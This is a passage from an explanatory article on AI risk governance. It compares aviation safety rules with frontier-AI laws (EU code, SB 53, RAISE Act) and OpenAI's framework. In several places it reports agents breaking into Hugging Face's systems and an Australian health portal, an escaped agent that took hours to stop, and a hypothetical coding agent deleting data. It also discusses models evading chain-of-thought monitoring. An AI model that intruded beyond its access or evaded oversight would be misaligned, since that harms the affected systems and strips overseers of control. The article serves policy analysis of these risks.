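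For each affordance, people should ask whether the task requires it and how much harm the system could do with it at worst. They should then restrict permissions to the minimum. A coding agent that has to read an emailed error report needs access to the mailbox, but not permission to send email. Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment in a few contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

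They expect commercial and military pressure to weaken such limits over time. Society would then enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough abilities and access that one malfunction could cause a loss of control. They recommend avoiding this state. If it arrives, they recommend acting as though a loss of control could happen at any time, with continuous monitoring, limits on what the system can affect, and emergency response plans that are easy to carry out.

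Stix and colleagues argue that a society in this state would almost certainly lose control eventually, since every deployment is "a roll of the dice". That depends on how the risk changes over time. If it stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control is 63% over a century and keeps rising towards 100%. But if it starts at 1% and people learn enough to halve it every decade, the total chance never exceeds about 18%. Those are still terrible odds if the outcome is extinction, but the difference is a reason to work on reducing the risk early, which a belief that disaster is inevitable might discourage.

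Being able to recover from most catastrophes can also be a misleading goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it proves final. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and one in ten would be final, so the chance of a final one is 1%. A new safeguard prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes and a fifth of the final ones. The chance of a final catastrophe falls to 0.8%, but the share of catastrophes that are final rises from 10% to about 15%, so the safeguard would look harmful to anyone who tracked only that share.

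### Plans that encourage risk-taking

The opposite mistake is to improve recovery and then take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. People are less careful when something protects them from the consequences. If better emergency plans cut the share of catastrophes that are unrecoverable from one in 10 to one in 20, but the confidence they inspired raised the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 25%, the chance of an unrecoverable one would rise from 1% to 1.25%.

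Leaving aside its cost, a plan that saves a share r of each loss does more harm than good once failures become more than

1 ÷ (1 − r)

times as frequent. A plan that saves half the loss is useless if failures double, whereas one that saves 90% leaves room for a tenfold increase. Some of the extra risk may also be worth taking. A company with excellent backups can reasonably let its agent do more, just as a driver with good brakes can reasonably go faster. This defence doesn't work for irreversible harm, where r is zero and any extra risk makes people worse off unless it brings some other benefit.

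Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that planning for failure doesn't weaken the case for prevention, which still gives the best return for the effort against existential risk. Companies therefore have no good reason to relax prevention, but they may do so anyway. Mengesha gives the example of Anthropic, which has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This advance plan would allow less prevention at a more dangerous time.

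The coding company can check itself for moral hazard. It already counts the agent's destructive commands, so it can compare the rate before and after it buys a better backup. It can also require a separate decision before anyone gives the agent new permissions, so that a successful restore doesn't automatically lead to looser rules.

### Plans that are only symbols

A plan may also fail to protect anyone. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke examined plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war, including the oil industry's plans for spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. He calls them "fantasy documents", which had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisations themselves that somebody was in control. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, he recalls looking through the public library in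 Valdez, the port at the end of the Alaskan pipeline, and finding that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

In a Grist (2010) interview with Clarke after the blowout at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, the interviewer remarked that BP seemed to have planned little beyond the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well.

Clarke and Perrow studied Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island that never went into commercial service. They argue that organisations use unrealistic plans to justify increasingly complex systems, to themselves as well as to others, and that this is one reason organisations fail to learn. Such a plan would prevent almost none of the loss from a failure, and it makes failure more likely by helping a dangerous project go ahead.

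Clarke chose extreme disasters, so his cases don't show that most plans are fantasies. Replit's rollback and Railway's snapshots both worked. But before an emergency, it can be hard to tell a working plan from a symbolic one. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews presumably looked like a sound precaution until the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed it.

Simple arithmetic exposes some fantasy documents. Checking 50,000 corrupted records by hand at two minutes each would take the coding company about 1,700 hours, or ten people four weeks, so a plan to finish by the next morning is unrealistic. Drills expose others, and they give the company a figure for r. Suppose a rehearsal of the move to another hosting provider shows that the plan would save only 5% of the loss instead of half. The break-even probability then rises from 0.1% to 1%, the top of the experts' range, and the company should repair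 the plan or stop paying for it.

Mengesha proposes a public registry to make symbolic plans harder to get away with. AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their responses to a set of scenarios, including what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if their triggers were met and they failed to act. Comparing the filings might reveal that two organisations were each waiting for the other to move first. But a company could protect its bond by choosing triggers that are unlikely to be met, or by promptly carrying out a plan that doesn't work. The registry would therefore need people who can reject weak triggers and insist on realistic drills.

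## What regulators require: estimates, plans or both

Aviation regulators can already reject a weak plan. Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker must satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that any failure that would kill several people is "extremely improbable" and that no single failure could cause it. The rule appears in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

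The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Under a second requirement, which sets no numerical threshold, engineers must assume that any one part can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and design the aircraft to survive the failure.

### Why an airliner has to meet both requirements

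Each requirement rules out designs that the other would allow. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two pumps fail together, and each pump fails once in 1,000 flight hours. No single failure is fatal, but if the pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times more often than the numerical limit allows. Now suppose the aircraft crashes if one valve fails, and the valve's maker calculates that this happens once in 10 billion hours. The design meets the numerical limit but is still unacceptable, because the calculation may have left something out. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient because the methods and data are too uncertain.

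The FAA will excuse a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it won't happen. The maker is not allowed to use a probability to argue that it won't.

Several failures count as one if the maker can't show that they are independent. If this rule applied to the company with the coding agent, a command that deletes both the live data and the only backup would be a single failure. The company would have to change the design without first finding out whether 0.5% or 5% of the agent's destructive commands do this.

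In 2024 the FAA also tightened its rule on hidden failures. If two failures are enough to cause a crash, and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the maker must now show that another safeguard would be impractical, that the second failure is rare, and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. An unusable backup is also a hidden failure, and the coding company's figure of 1 in 50 is 20 times the FAA's limit.

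The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit for systems of one in 10 million. They then assumed that no more than 100 different system failures could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

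This precise-looking limit is based on a few round numbers. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

Regulators don't insist on a probability when they see no way to calculate one. Evacuations differ so much that the FAA exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the rule, and requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. For complex software, it relies on rules for the development process, known as development assurance.

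The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has nearly the same requirements for large aircraft, and has extended development assurance to machine learning. Its 2024 guidance calls for "learning assurance", in which developers justify their choice of training data, control the training process and show that the model works across the conditions it will operate in. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not fully autonomous ones. Learning assurance provides evidence that developers worked carefully, but it can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, so the aircraft still has to be able to survive the model's mistakes.

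### What the frontier-AI rules ask for

The rules for frontier AI are much looser. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as one voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

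Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to build risk models, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide in advance what risk they will accept. They must also send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They can give the estimate as a score, a position on a risk matrix or a description in words instead of a number. Each developer also sets its own risk limits, mainly as tiers of capability.

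The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) often requires at least "state of the art" methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Specialists disagree about what the state of the art is, so developers have a lot of room to choose their methods.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of the duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they would respond to a critical safety incident. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*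 (Goodwin, 2025) explains this requirement for California.

The two laws define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They set no limit on its probability. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage such risks.

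New York originally planned to go further. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the version signed in December 2025, under which developers had to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing it. That version didn't define how much risk was unreasonable. In March 2026 the governor signed a final version closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers now have to disclose how they assess the risk, but the act no longer includes the "unreasonable risk" test.

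| Rule | Estimate of probability | Capability threshold | Prepared response | Report after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but it need not be a number | Yes, set by the developer | Safeguards against the risks the developer identifies | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, set by the developer | Developer describes how it would respond | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, set by the developer | Developer describes how it would respond | Yes |

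A business that only buys an AI application doesn't usually have these duties, as The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out. These laws therefore don't require the coding company to have an estimate or a plan before it gives its agent access to the production database.

### Which incidents developers must report

The rules are most precise about what happens after a failure:

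| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
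| New York's RAISE Act | Developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Mayer Brown (2025) confirms that California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it gives the developer no incentive to notice a failure sooner.

The definitions are also narrow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

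- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so the intrusion would count only under the last heading, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. The same is true of an agent's intrusion into an Australian health portal in June. OpenAI told the Australian government about that incident 30 days after discovering it, and New York's 72-hour limit probably wouldn't have applied. These near misses are among the best available evidence about how developers lose control of agents,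 and a law meant to warn officials of coming dangers should arguably require developers to report them.

Under the New York State Senate's text, an incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, so analysts still won't be able to calculate a failure rate. The public will see only anonymised summaries. California's summaries are due to begin by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's are due to begin a year later.

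Both states also collect confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York expects these every three months unless it agrees to another schedule. The summaries are useful because they cover internal use, and the July intrusion came from a model that was being tested. They also give officials some information before anything goes wrong.

### How OpenAI turns the rules into practice

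OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's law and the European code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own decisions about severe risks.

In the new framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from three sources: cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is still developing a method for a fourth, harmful manipulation, and expects to deal with dangers such as political influence campaigns mainly by monitoring models after release.

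In the framework, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the first three sources but gives no probabilities. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Engineers can test for abilities like these, but a model's tier doesn't show how likely it is to use them.

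If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI says it won't deploy the model without adding more safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records why and lists foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification. Listing these conditions is good practice, similar to looking for defeaters in a safety case. But OpenAI's framework doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, so an outsider can't tell whether a decision was consistent with it.

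OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers how staff detect, classify, contain and investigate an incident and decide whether to report it. The plan lists warnings from employees as one way to detect incidents.

Before the July intrusion, OpenAI therefore had the kind of plan the laws call for, but the people leading the response still didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. A drill might have exposed the problem. The framework mentions penetration tests, in which experts try to break through OpenAI's security, but no rehearsals of the incident plan. Even after an incident, OpenAI "may" conduct a review "if needed". OpenAI may hold drills without disclosing them.

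### Do the plans have to work?

Neither state law requires a developer to rehearse its response. In the European *Code of Practice for GPAI*, the commitment on serious incidents covers tracking, documenting and reporting them. The code also recognises that developers should continuously assess whether their safeguards work, which a strict regulator could interpret to include drills. METR's (2025) outline of a safety framework, which draws on the code, goes a little further by including a heading for readiness to respond to serious incidents.

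The FAA asks aircraft makers tougher questions about their plans. If a maker relies on pilots to deal with a failure, the FAA wants it to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. For equipment that could catch fire or release toxic gas, the FAA considers testing the protection as important as choosing it. To meet the first expectation, OpenAI would have to show what an escaped agent could do if staff took two and a half hours to stop it, as they did in September.

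### The case for leaving the method open

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the state laws' approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule written in 2024 might have named a benchmark that every leading model now passes, and developers would still have to run it.

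Lawmakers also have no good method to impose. British regulators could start from an accident rate when they set their limit for Concorde, but nobody has one for catastrophes caused by frontier models. The SaferAI team that built the most detailed models of AI-enabled cyber attacks advised against using its exact numbers for decisions. A legal limit of, say, one in a million a year would lead companies to produce calculations that meet it, and no regulator could show that the calculations were wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that better risk models will depend on independent evaluation and on institutions that keep the models up to date, neither of which a fixed formula would provide.

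Disclosure requirements can also be enforced. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

### The case against

These fines are small for companies of this size. Experts estimate that the computing alone for OpenAI's investigation into the July incident cost at least $4 million, so breaking a promise to investigate could cost less than keeping it. The penalty also encourages vague promises. A developer that promises to stop a runaway agent within 30 minutes breaks its framework if it takes an hour, but it is hard to prove that a developer has broken a promise to "respond appropriately".

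Flexible rules also leave developers to judge themselves. In September 2026 California adopted two laws meant to reduce this problem. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 will set up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence.

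The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits of safety compliance from 2027, and that a new research centre in New York will help officials review developers' frameworks. The centre could matter more than the audits, because companies choose the thresholds in their own frameworks. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 can establish that a company followed its framework, but a company with weak thresholds can still pass.

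Individual limits also don't add up to a limit for society. The British regulators began with the total risk from aircraft systems and divided it among the possible failures. Suppose a government would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and five developers each had 20 ways of causing one. Each way could then have a yearly probability of at most

1/1,000 ÷ (5 × 20) = 1/100,000

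Without a shared limit on total risk, each of the five developers might accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 in good faith, leaving the public with a combined risk of about 1 in 200.

If nobody can estimate these risks well, regulators have good reason not to demand a precise probability, but they can still require developers to test their plans, because a drill doesn't need one. Regulators could also borrow the single-failure rule and require developers to show that no single broken safeguard would let a model cause a catastrophe, however reliable that safeguard seems. Developers would have to count several safeguards as one if a single gap in a sandbox or mistake by a monitor could defeat them all. The rule would be hard to apply to a model used by millions of people in unpredictable ways, but easier to apply to an internal training run, which has a limited number of safeguards, all under the developer's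 control.

A regulator could start with something simpler, such as a yearly unannounced exercise like the one suggested for the coding company. Publishing detailed results might help an attacker, so developers could send them through the confidential channels California and New York have already set up for summaries of internal risk.
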